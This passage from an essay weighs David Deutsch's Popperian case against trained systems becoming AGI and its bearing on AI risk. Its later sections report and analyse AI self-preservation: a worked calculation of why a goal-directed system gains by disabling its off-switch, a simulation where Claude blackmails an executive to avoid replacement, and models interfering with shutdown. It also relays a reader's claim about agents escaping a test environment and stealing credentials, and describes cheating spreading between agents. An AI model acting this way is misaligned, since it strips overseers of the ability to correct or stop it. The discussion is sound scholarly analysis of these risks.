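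The fourth premise is harder to reconcile with the whole pattern of results. In the same autumn, trained systems devised a new code for the Unique Games proof and worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, yet they judged their own research poorly. If the ability to explain were all or nothing, a defender would have to say either that none of the successes involved any explaining or that these systems are universal explainers limited by poor vision and judgement. The second answer would make them AGI by the one criterion Deutsch treats as decisive. It is simpler to suppose that explaining involves several abilities and that these systems have only some of them.

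## Choosing one's own problems, and what would count as a test

Deutsch expects an AGI to choose what to work on and change its mind about it, as well as to create explanations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he writes that it would have "no specifiable functionality". Programmers can say what would count as a correct output of a payroll program before they write it, but nobody could write such a specification for a person. An AGI could also refuse requests, including a request to demonstrate that it is an AGI.

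### Declining to win at chess

Deutsch explains this with chess. A chess program gives every finished game a value: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backwards through the tree of possible continuations, assuming that each side will choose its best move. If $s$ is a position and $s_m$ the position after move $m$, then

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\max_m V(s_m) & \text{on the program's turn}\\ \min_m V(s_m) & \text{on the opponent's turn}\end{cases}$$

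The full tree is too big to search, so real programs estimate most of these values, but they still play the move with the highest value. Suppose one move leads to a dull endgame that wins by force, and another leads to a fascinating position that is a draw with best play. The moves have values of 1 and 0, so the program plays the first. An AGI might prefer the second, or lose interest and propose a different game.

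A programmer could try to build this in by adding a bonus for interesting positions. If the dull position scores 0.1 for interest, the fascinating one scores 0.9, and interest counts double, the totals are 1.2 and 1.8, and the program now gives up the win. Its goal is more complicated, but somebody else still chose it. The program can't decide that today it would rather win, just as the original program couldn't decide to give up a win for a more interesting position.

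This describes chess engines well, but a language model playing chess in words can still break off the game, remark on the position or invent a variant with new rules. Training by reward can make such outputs rarer, though. If a model declines to finish 1% of its games and scores nothing for those, training it to win will push that 1% towards zero. Deutsch's complaint about narrowing therefore applies to this stage of training, at least when the score measures only one thing.

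Developers also train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. Deutsch probably wouldn't count this as disobedience, since the model is doing what its developers want. But parents also train children to refuse things, and most people would say that an adult's honesty is her own even if her parents taught it to her. It seems to be hers because she can question it and might change it. A language model can question an aim during a conversation, but its conclusion usually doesn't last. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that current AI has a "goldfish brain" because what it finds out during a session does not change the model (heise online, *Google DeepMind CEO*).

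### Does training have to go?

Deutsch concludes that the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped". He expects that even testing an AGI during its creation would do harm. He imagines a school that teaches disobedience as a compulsory subject, with an exam at the end of term and presumably extra credit for pupils who skip it. Like those pupils, a program that disobeys because it was ordered to is still obeying. A broken program also fails to play chess, so not playing isn't enough to show that a program has chosen anything.

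The paradox shows that disobedience makes a poor training target, but it leaves open whether a system trained towards something else could have aims of its own. Natural selection has a fixed criterion, favouring whatever leaves more copies of its genes, yet it produced people who use contraception and join monasteries. Deutsch's own theory of human origins supports the same point. In an interview for the podcast Strange Loop, he says that creativity evolved because it helped people to pick up their culture, by guessing what others were doing and why. People later used it for science, which had played no part in its evolution.

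A defender could answer that natural selection exerts only loose control. It acts on whole organisms, once per lifetime, whereas reward training can correct a model's individual answers millions of times, leaving less room for aims that nobody intended. This is a sensible reason to expect trained systems to be less independent than people, but it supports only a difference of degree.

### Intelligence or autonomy?

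A trained system might come up with a new explanation of dark matter when an astronomer asks for one, do the same for high-temperature superconductivity when someone else asks, and do nothing when nobody asks it anything. Such a system would refute the claim that trained systems cannot create new explanations. But it would have no problems of its own, so Deutsch would not call it an AGI.

He would probably deny that such a system could exist. He holds that objectives are ideas that people improve as they search, so anyone who couldn't change them would be bad at the search. His example in the Strange Loop interview is a gardener who has no fixed idea of the finished garden and keeps guessing what it should be while working on it. He contrasts this with adding 357 to 753, which he calls mindless.

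Max Planck's work on the radiation from hot bodies is a better example. In October 1900 he had a formula that matched the measurements. A system whose only objective was to fit the data would have stopped there. Planck wanted to know why the formula worked, and within two months he had introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts. To do so, he had to adopt Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical methods, which he had long resisted.

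So solving hard problems requires the freedom to change one's objectives along the way, but it may not require the freedom to change the final one. The system that proved the Unique Games Conjecture had a fixed target and still came up with a new code while pursuing it. Similarly, a person can be a great scientist while working all her life on problems that an employer assigns.

Deutsch's account of prehistory also implies that people can create explanations without choosing their own aims. He thinks that for hundreds of thousands of years, people used this ability only to learn language and toolmaking from one another, because their cultures suppressed every other use of it. Everyone was left with the same aims of avoiding punishment and gaining reward. He says that adults had "in effect been reduced to AIs". Deutsch can point out that they invented almost nothing, which is evidence that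 fixed aims waste the ability to explain, though not that they remove it.

Choosing one's own aims is therefore better understood as a criterion of autonomy than of intelligence. Deutsch uses it to define a person, and it belongs in that definition. But showing that training produces obedient systems would not show that it cannot produce intelligent ones.

### Altman's question

Deutsch has nevertheless agreed to one test. On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. According to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, the publisher's head, Mathias Döpfner, asked Altman about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by putting Deutsch on a live link from Oxford.

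Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell "its story of how it did it", including which problems it had considered and why it had chosen them. Altman added that the result would still look like the output of a language model, according to the full question in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it ...*. He asked whether that would be enough, and Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," as quoted in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

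Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering much else. Deutsch believes that anything able to create one such explanation can create all of them, which would answer the objection, but people who reject that premise should share the magazine's doubt.

The story probably matters more to Deutsch than the physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that thinking is mainly choosing motivations. If a user had asked for a theory of quantum gravity, the story would include little about choosing the problem. For this reason, the theory of quantum gravity that Chandrasekaran wrote with GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 does not meet the condition, even if the doubts about the theory were resolved.

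Both halves of the test are hard to judge. Physicists expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong at energies about $10^{15}$ times those of the largest particle collider, so they might argue for decades about whether GPT-8 had solved the problem. And a language model can write a convincing but false account of its reasoning. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model to add 36 and 59 and explain how it had done it. The model described the school method of carrying the one, but its internal activity showed one process estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. People also misreport how they reached their conclusions, so the judges would need a record of the work as well as the system's account of it.

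### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis suggested testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He has also said that a system must come up with groundbreaking conjectures itself, not just prove them, which is close to Deutsch's view. But if the examiners tell the system to look for a better theory of gravity, they have chosen its problem, and the test measures only creativity.

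The 1911 cut-off also makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published his idea about acceleration and gravity in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun would bend starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. The training data could include both papers. If that idea was the leap, as Zahavy argues, a 1906 cut-off would be a far better test. The 1911 cut-off would still test something, since the deflection under general relativity is roughly twice the 1911 figure.

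Several groups have trained models on old texts, so far with little success. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a summary of a report in Nature, says that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But the model mostly imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the observations.

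The largest such model in the spring of 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, mention Hassabis's question but report no attempt to answer it. They tested whether talkie could learn to program from a few examples, although its training text contained nothing about digital computers. It got some very short programs right. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

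These models are weak partly because there is much less old text than modern text, and because software that reads scanned pages fills it with errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on raw scans was only 30% as efficient as training on versions that people had typed out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that its model did about as well on one set of science questions as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. Nobody would expect a modern model of that standard to revolutionise physics, so a historical model's failure to do so is little evidence of what training can do.

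A smaller experiment has the same problem. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), a model with 110 million weights sometimes produced statements about a moving Earth after training only on texts that put the Earth at the centre. These were isolated sentences, not steps towards a theory. Only 2–3% of the model's outputs were geocentric, so it barely reproduced the theory it was supposed to overturn.

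Success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge gets into the training text through misdated documents, new introductions and editors' footnotes. Talkie, for example, has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. One footnote about curved spacetime might spoil Hassabis's test. Telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably work either, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

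*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much memory can inflate a model's apparent ability. In three historical cases and two invented ones, a modern model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two rival proposals had reinterpreted the known facts, a task on which guessing would score 50%. One case compared Einstein's relativity with Lorentz's aether theory. The researchers then renamed everything in the descriptions so that the model would not recognise the cases.

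| Case | Real names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All | 87% | 48% |

The model still recognized relativity after the renaming because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ identifies it whatever the quantities are called. The results show that a correct answer about a famous discovery is poor evidence of the ability to make one. But the test used one fairly small model and only 60 trials for each column, so it doesn't show that the best models of late 2026 would also drop to chance.

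*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests getting around the problem by inventing worlds with hidden laws and testing whether a system can find simple theories of them. The answer can't have leaked, and the designers can check whether the system has found it. The ARC games are a small version of this test. The paper argues that if systems succeeded in such worlds but found nothing comparable in real physics, the obstacle might lie in physics, because the remaining theories could be too complex or too hard to test.

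### What would refute the claim

Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and he wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would do so. "No trained system is an AGI" has the right logical form, because a single trained AGI would refute it. The opposite claim, that some trained system will one day be an AGI, cannot be refuted as it stands, because any number of failures is compatible with a later success. It becomes refutable only when someone adds a date and a definition of AGI.

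Refuting the argument also requires people to be able to recognise an AGI. They can do so if AGI is defined by performance, but if it means a person, Deutsch offers no criterion and says only that he agrees with Turing that "we'll know an AGI when we see one". Without a criterion, a defender of the argument can indefinitely deny that any system is an AGI.

Deutsch's answer to Altman is important because it makes his claim refutable in practice. To his credit, he named in advance an observation that would refute it, and he accepted that the observation would count even if the system looked like a language model. But the standard is extremely high. No human physicist has met it, although Deutsch counts every one of them as a general intelligence. A trained system as creative as an ordinary physicist could therefore exist for years without refuting his claim.

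In the Strange Loop interview, Deutsch gives a different answer. When the interviewer, Joel Hellermark, asked what would be a sign of AGI, Deutsch said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it, rather than anything in the machine. The two answers are compatible if he meant that such a theory would be a sign of progress and that GPT-8's physics would prove AGI had been achieved. But together they mean that nothing a trained system does short of full success counts as progress towards AGI. In the same interview he said that language models had perhaps doubled his writing speed, and that their development was heading in "almost the opposite" direction from AGI.

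The narrower claim that trained systems cannot create new explanations is easier to test, and Zahavy's version is clearer than most. He claims that a language model without a world model is structurally incapable of proposing the founding assumptions of a successful new physical theory, so his claim would be false if one did. Few others have committed in advance to a test. The defenders on LessWrong who said what would impress them are an exception, and trained systems have since achieved one of the results they named, learning the rules of unfamiliar games.

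Defenders might reply that theirs is a philosophical theory, which Popper did not require to be refutable. But he did require such theories to be open to criticism, and Deutsch's own criticism of explanations that are easy to vary applies to this one. When a system succeeds at something, defenders usually credit its programmers or the people who wrote its training text. They could say the same about any success, so their explanation is as easy to vary as the story of Demeter. To make it hard to vary, they would have to say which text or which programmer supplied the idea. Models trained only on old texts could eventually help, because they limit whose ideas a system can have borrowed.

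### The same charge against the other side

In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Mossel (2026) applies Popper's standard to claims that language models reason, derive new science or have human-level general intelligence. He argues that such claims are not rigorous science because nobody can refute them. Outsiders cannot search the training data to check that a finding is new, and they cannot repeat the result because companies keep updating their models. Reports often leave out the transcripts of what people typed, so readers cannot tell where an idea came from, and seldom mention failed attempts.

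Mossel wrote in January 2026, before the year's best-known proofs, and some of his objections apply less to them. A proof that Lean accepts stays correct even if the model that found it no longer exists. Specialists can often tell whether an idea is new without searching the training data, as Moshkovitz did with the code for Unique Games. One success is enough to show that a system *can* do something, however many attempts failed. The failures matter a great deal for judging how reliably it can, since solving five of six problems attempted is very different from solving five of six thousand.

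His point about transcripts is as strong as ever, and the dispute over Navier–Stokes illustrates it well. Transcripts would matter even more in Altman's test, because Deutsch's agreement depended on GPT-8 having chosen the problem itself. Nobody could tell whether it had without a full record of what people had asked it to do.

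## What follows for arguments about AI risk

Deutsch accepts that AI can be dangerous, but he thinks most warnings describe the wrong kind of machine. He regards trained systems as tools, which can do harm through misuse or accident. An AGI in his sense would be a person, and he writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". The best-known warnings concern a machine that is neither, such as Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Deutsch thinks such a machine is impossible, because anything creative enough to outwit humanity could also come to doubt that paperclips are worth making.

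The division between tools and people matters in practice because the two should be treated in opposite ways. Engineers may restrict a tool as much as they like. Deutsch says that giving Siri humiliating tasks harms nobody, since a present-day AI is not a mentally disabled AGI. Restricting an AGI that way would be seriously wrong, and he thinks it would also make the AGI more dangerous.

### A mind with a single goal

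Deutsch's case against the paperclip maker relies on his account of prehistoric cultures, whose members could not use their creativity to solve problems they had not foreseen. He concludes that creativity "forced into a monomaniacal channel" loses much of its power to deal with surprises, so a fanatical AGI would be a weaker opponent than a free one.

But the cultures Deutsch describes discouraged all new ideas, including new ways of reaching old goals. A paperclip maker would have a fixed final goal but could think freely about metallurgy, finance or deception. People have done creative work under roughly those conditions. The Soviet secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him in a prison design bureau, where he and his fellow prisoners designed the Tu-2, a successful wartime bomber. Deutsch could answer that the police controlled Tupolev's task but not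 his mind, and that a mind built to be unable to question its goal would lose far more creativity. That may be so, but nobody knows how much more. Deutsch himself lists "mentally warped (or enslaved) AGIs" among the weapons that enemies of civilisation might use, so he seems to accept that such minds could exist and do harm. His argument therefore depends on how large the handicap is, and great speed or many copies might make up for it.

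Some of Deutsch's readers argue from morality instead. One of them, who writes the blog Deep Dish, stopped fearing an AI catastrophe partly because of Deutsch and explained why in a 2025 post. Moral views are explanations too, according to the post, so a mind better than ours at explaining would also be morally better. This would refute the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Readers had already objected that people are universal explainers and have still bred and killed some two trillion animals since factory farming began.

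The blogger answered further critics in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. One observed that a paperclip maker could also explain itself, by saying that someone programmed it to make paperclips. Lance Bush, a psychology lecturer at Cornell, objected that talk of the "best" moral explanation assumes a standard independent of anyone's preferences, which is what defenders of the thesis doubt. The blogger replied with an example of Deutsch's. A bestselling book by a slave would not have logically contradicted the claim that providence intended black people for slavery, but it would have spoiled many people's explanations of why slavery was right.

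That account explains well how facts can change the moral views of people who want to justify what they do, but it gives no reason to think that every intelligent system would want to justify what it does.

### Equal hardware and unequal speed

Deutsch also rejects the idea that an AGI might be to people as people are to insects. He infers from the universality of computation that a human brain can think whatever an AGI can, given enough time and memory. He adds that technology can make people and AGIs equal in both, since the hardware that speeds up AGIs will also speed up human thought. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* goes further and denies that hardware holds thinkers back. It argues that people do not fully use the brains they have, and that how fast they learn depends less on hardware than on what they already know and which bad ideas block better ones.

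Even if no thought is beyond people in principle, it matters who has it first. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would do a century's thinking in about five weeks. If people needed ten years to build the devices that let them keep up, the faster mind would have had the equivalent of 10,000 years to prepare. Patel raised a simpler form of this objection with Deutsch, saying that a brain's memory and speed are not easy to expand.

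Vaden Masrani defended Deutsch's side in a podcast discussion that Deep Dish transcribes. He said that someone with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon, and that people and AGIs have to wait for experiments. Nobody knows for certain why we sleep, for example, and however fast a mind generates theories of sleep, it still has to recruit volunteers and build equipment to test them. His co-host, Ben Chugg, agreed that experiments take time but disagreed about the laptop, because people still do nearly all their creative thinking in their heads.

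A formula that engineers use for computers, Amdahl's law, shows how much depends on the kind of work. If thinking takes up a fraction $f$ of a project and becomes $k$ times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

With thinking a thousand times faster, this gives:

| Share of the project that is thinking | Whole project is faster by a factor of |
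|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Masrani is therefore right about research on sleep, but mathematics, programming and planning a fraud require few experiments. OpenAI's 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, or about a century of continuous work in total. The blogger sided with Chugg and conceded that an AGI that thought very fast might be a far greater threat than any human, even though we could understand everything it knew.

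### Rights, obedience and the open society

Deutsch argues that people should protect themselves from AGIs by treating them as people. He says that members of an open society, Popper's term for one in which people are free to criticise and change its institutions, have no inherent tendency to violence, and that an AGI raised in such a society with full rights would have no more reason to attack it than anyone else's children do. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* adds a theory of parenting called Taking Children Seriously, which holds that parents should persuade children and never force them. The theory's advocates want developers to raise AGIs in the same way.

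In the 2019 collection that includes Deutsch's essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nobody could hold a robot to a promise, because a robot with a backup copy has nothing to fear from punishment. Deutsch replied that courts could fine an AGI, and that an AGI that copies itself has to share its possessions with the copy, because a running copy needs hardware. He compared a criminal AGI with a backup to a gangster who sends underlings to take the blame. More importantly, he thinks fear of punishment is not the main reason people keep their promises.

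This works best when each person is weak compared with everyone else together. One of the blogger's readers wrote that he would worry about a random human who acquired superhuman powers, because someone powerful enough no longer needs other people's goodwill. An AGI willing to break into other people's computers would also not need to share its own possessions with its copies. Full rights cause another problem that does not arise with children. An AGI that could make ten million copies of itself, each with a vote, could decide the elections of most countries.

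Deutsch's objection to obedience is mainly moral. He says that creating an AGI that cannot help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child without the mental capacity to choose a path in life. He adds that such a person would be entitled to rebel, and that sooner or later some would. A 2022 comment on Häggström's blog quoted an admirer of Deutsch who called it "appalling" that researchers want to build "friendly AI". The admirer regarded such an AI as a slave unable to disagree with its owners, and also expected the attempt to fail for technical reasons.

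If AGIs are people, this objection is hard to dismiss, but it does not apply to every kind of training. Deutsch condemns removing a mind's ability to question what it was taught. Many people would want a guarantee that a safe machine will never reason its way out of its values, which is close to what he condemns. If AGIs are people, securing that guarantee would wrong them.

To follow Deutsch's advice, people also have to know whether a system is a tool or a person, and he offers no test for that. If they mistake a person for a tool, they commit the wrong he describes and may provoke a rebellion. If they mistake a tool for a person, they may give property, legal protection and freedom from shutdown to a system that has no understanding of right and wrong. The safest response may be to avoid building systems that are hard to classify, but Deutsch could not easily recommend that, since he wants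 AGIs to exist.

### Forecasting knowledge that nobody has yet

Many arguments about AI risk include forecasts, and Popper had a general objection to forecasts about knowledge. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, and that no one can therefore predict the future course of history. The second claim is the most important. Anyone predicting in 1900 what Einstein would publish in 1915 would have had to write down the theory, and so would have discovered it in 1900. Popper also argued more formally that neither a calculating machine nor a society of such machines can work out its own future results before reaching them.

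Brett Hall uses this objection in a series of videos about *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that leads to either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The convert who explained his change of mind on the Effective Altruism Forum took many of his examples from Hall. He argued that admitting the scenario's dates may be wrong does not answer the objection, because the AI Futures Project cannot know that the necessary discoveries will be made at all.

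A reader replied that some forecasters have good records, and another answered that none of them has ever predicted the *content* of a scientific discovery. Both are right. Popper's argument rules out predicting what will be discovered, but not forecasting a trend that depends on future discoveries. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He was roughly right, though he could not have described the inventions that made this possible. A reader of Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who has criticised predictions of an AI takeover, wrote that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, agents would go from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks in 28 months, and this forecast does not require knowing how anyone will build them.

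Popper would have warned that a trend, unlike a law, can end when its causes do. That is a good reason to doubt exact dates and detailed stories such as *AI 2027*, but not to ignore a trend that is continuing. He also accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions. Most serious warnings about AI are predictions of this kind, about what would happen if somebody built a certain type of system.

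Popper's argument applies equally to reassuring forecasts. The convert predicts that AI will remain a tool, that it will not cause long-term unemployment, and that the future will be richer, safer and recognisably human. Each of these outcomes depends on what people or machines will discover. One of his critics pointed out that if prediction is impossible, nobody can be confident that a superintelligence would leave us alive.

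A defender can reply that some claims about the future follow from explanations rather than from forecasts of new knowledge. Physicists, for example, do not need to foresee future engineering to say that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine. This reply would defend the claim that training will never produce an explainer if the premises behind that claim were as well tested as the conservation of energy, but it would not defend the claim about unemployment.

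In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that ignorance of future knowledge biases people towards pessimism, because they can already see the problems but not the future solutions. This is often true, but future knowledge also brings dangers that nobody has foreseen. In 1930 no one worried about nuclear chain reactions, which Leo Szilard thought of three years later.

If nobody can foresee either the dangers or the remedies, it is less clear what to do. Deutsch distrusts the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from a technology that might cause grave harm. Boudry distrusts it too, because it leaves out what people lose by going without the technology, but he takes seriously an exception for harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. Deep Dish makes the same exception for AGI. There is support for this exception in Popper's own work, because he recommended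 reforming society in small steps so that people could notice and correct their mistakes, which would be impossible after a mistake that killed everyone.

### Harm without a person behind it

The main reply to Deutsch is that a system that competently pursues a goal can do great harm without being a person or creating explanations. One reader told Deep Dish that it makes no difference whether an AI really has goals if it behaves as though it does. Another mentioned biological weapons, where an AI could help a malicious person without intending or inventing anything.

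Deutsch answers that a system that cannot create explanations should fail when it meets a difficulty that neither its designers nor its training prepared it for. Creative opponents would make sure it met many such difficulties, so people should win in the long run.

Natural history gives some reason to doubt this. The plague bacterium cannot create explanations, yet in the fourteenth century it killed at least a third of the people of Europe, all of them universal explainers by Deutsch's account. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. Pathogens keep up with creative opponents by varying and multiplying. But people survived the plague and eventually understood it. An uncreative opponent can therefore cause a catastrophe, but whether it could cause extinction is much less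 certain.

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro also argued that a goal-directed system might resist control. Whatever its goal, a system is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps that goal. They call this instrumental convergence, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized it as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Suppose a system finishes its task 90% of the time if nobody interferes, and its operators have a 20% chance of switching it off first. If it cooperates, its chance of success is $0.8\times0.9=72\%$. If it can disable the switch, and doing so lowers its success rate from 90% to 85%, disabling the switch is still the better plan because 85% is higher than 72%. The calculation does not assume that the system feels fear, wants to live or understands what the task is for.

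In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says he thinks this argument relies on confusing the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every situation and serve survival, with the narrow targets that people give to machines. No chess program resists being unplugged a move before checkmate. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, he suggests giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running, plus a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero. Disabling the switch would then bring no reward, and cooperating would be the better plan. He adds that pursuing one objective at the expense of everything else would be "stupid" by most standards. This resembles Deutsch's point about monomania, but a plan can be stupid by most standards and still work.

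The rule "never resist shutdown" would solve the problem if developers could write it directly into a trained system. Instead, they can only penalise the resistance they notice during training and hope the system learns the habit they wanted. "Never resist shutdown" and "never resist shutdown while someone is checking" fit the same training record equally well, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same emeralds. Popper and Miller were right that examples never determine which generalisation a learner should adopt, and this is a reason to worry about trained systems. The reasoning behind the Popperian argument's first premise therefore supports some of the warnings the argument was meant to discredit.

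### Whether today's agents resist control

Human Progress describes a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude oversaw a fictional company's email. Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it, found evidence of an affair in the executive's inbox, and threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. Boudry thinks the model was continuing a story, since almost every detail of the set-up pointed towards blackmail. The Deep Dish blogger agrees, and adds that sessions with Claude end all the time without resistance.

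A reader of Human Progress pointed to experiments in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite instructions not to. Boudry answered that the same models comply when the wording changes, which looks more like role-play than a drive to survive. He is probably right that they have no such drive, but an agent that resists shutdown only in some situations is still a problem in those situations. Boudry himself advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

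Another of Boudry's readers said that OpenAI agents had left a closed test environment, stolen credentials and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader concluded that an AI can act against people without malice if it is competent enough at whatever it is trying to do.

Tests may also miss such behaviour. Suppose an agent is honest when it works alone but copies any teammate that cheats. Developers who test agents one at a time will conclude that it is honest, and will discover the problem only when many agents work together. Cheating by one agent could then spread through the whole group, even though no agent aims to rebel.

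None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. An agent whose conduct changes with the wording of its instructions is not pursuing a stable goal, so these cases are better evidence that AI agents are unreliable tools than that they would act like a paperclip maximizer. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe still has to explain how such agents would come to work together against people for long enough to succeed, and why people would fail to stop them.

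### Boudry's evolutionary argument

Boudry bases his case against an AI takeover on evolutionary biology, not on Deutsch's theory of knowledge. He comes closest to Deutsch in a paper with Vlerick, which finds no good reason to suspect an outer limit to human comprehension. He disagrees with Deutsch's followers about goals. They say that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right. Boudry accepts that intelligence implies nothing about goals, and thinks this is reassuring because an intelligent system might have no overarching goal at all. These views of intelligence and goals conflict, so a person cannot consistently be reassured by both arguments.

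Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* responds to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that competition between companies will subject AI systems to natural selection and make them selfish. They reply that selection by people works differently from selection in the wild. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves, and competing airlines made flying safer because passengers preferred safe airlines. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

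According to Quillette, the scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think that AI able to evolve might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry considers this further off than they do, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. A critic of Hall argues in *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense* that the real dividing line is between systems that maintain the conditions of their own existence, as a cell does, and systems that do not, such as a clock. A machine might cross that line without being able to explain anything.

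### Which warnings survive

Whether a warning survives depends on whether it needs a trained system to create explanations.

| Warning | If trained systems cannot create explanations | If they can |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to attack others | Survives | Survives, and the AI may invent new methods |
| Agents do damage while pursuing a task or score | Survives | Survives |
| Self-copying programs evolve beyond control | Survives | Survives |
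| AI researchers improve AI without limit | Fails once progress needs a new explanation | Possible |
| A trained system out-invents humanity for the sake of one goal | Fails | Possible |
| Artificial people rebel | Not until someone understands how to create them | Possible through training, perhaps before anyone notices |

Even if all of Deutsch's premises about knowledge are true, they rule out only the warnings that depend on AI inventing something. That would still be an important result, because those warnings are the most extreme. But a trained system could apply everything people already know, including how to make weapons, faster and more cheaply than they can. The sixth step of the argument therefore still depends on the assumption that only a creator of explanations can cause a catastrophe. The history of disease counts against that assumption, since diseases have caused catastrophes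 without creating explanations.

If the premises are false, the other warnings could be true, but that would still have to be shown. If the ability to explain has several parts and comes in degrees, as the results of 2026 suggest, trained systems may acquire more of it without a sudden jump that would alert people. Deutsch's moral objection might then apply to systems that companies are already training to obey. An inventive system is not necessarily hostile, so anyone who predicts a takeover would still have to show that training is likely to give such a system harmful aims and that the people and machines opposing it could not stop it.
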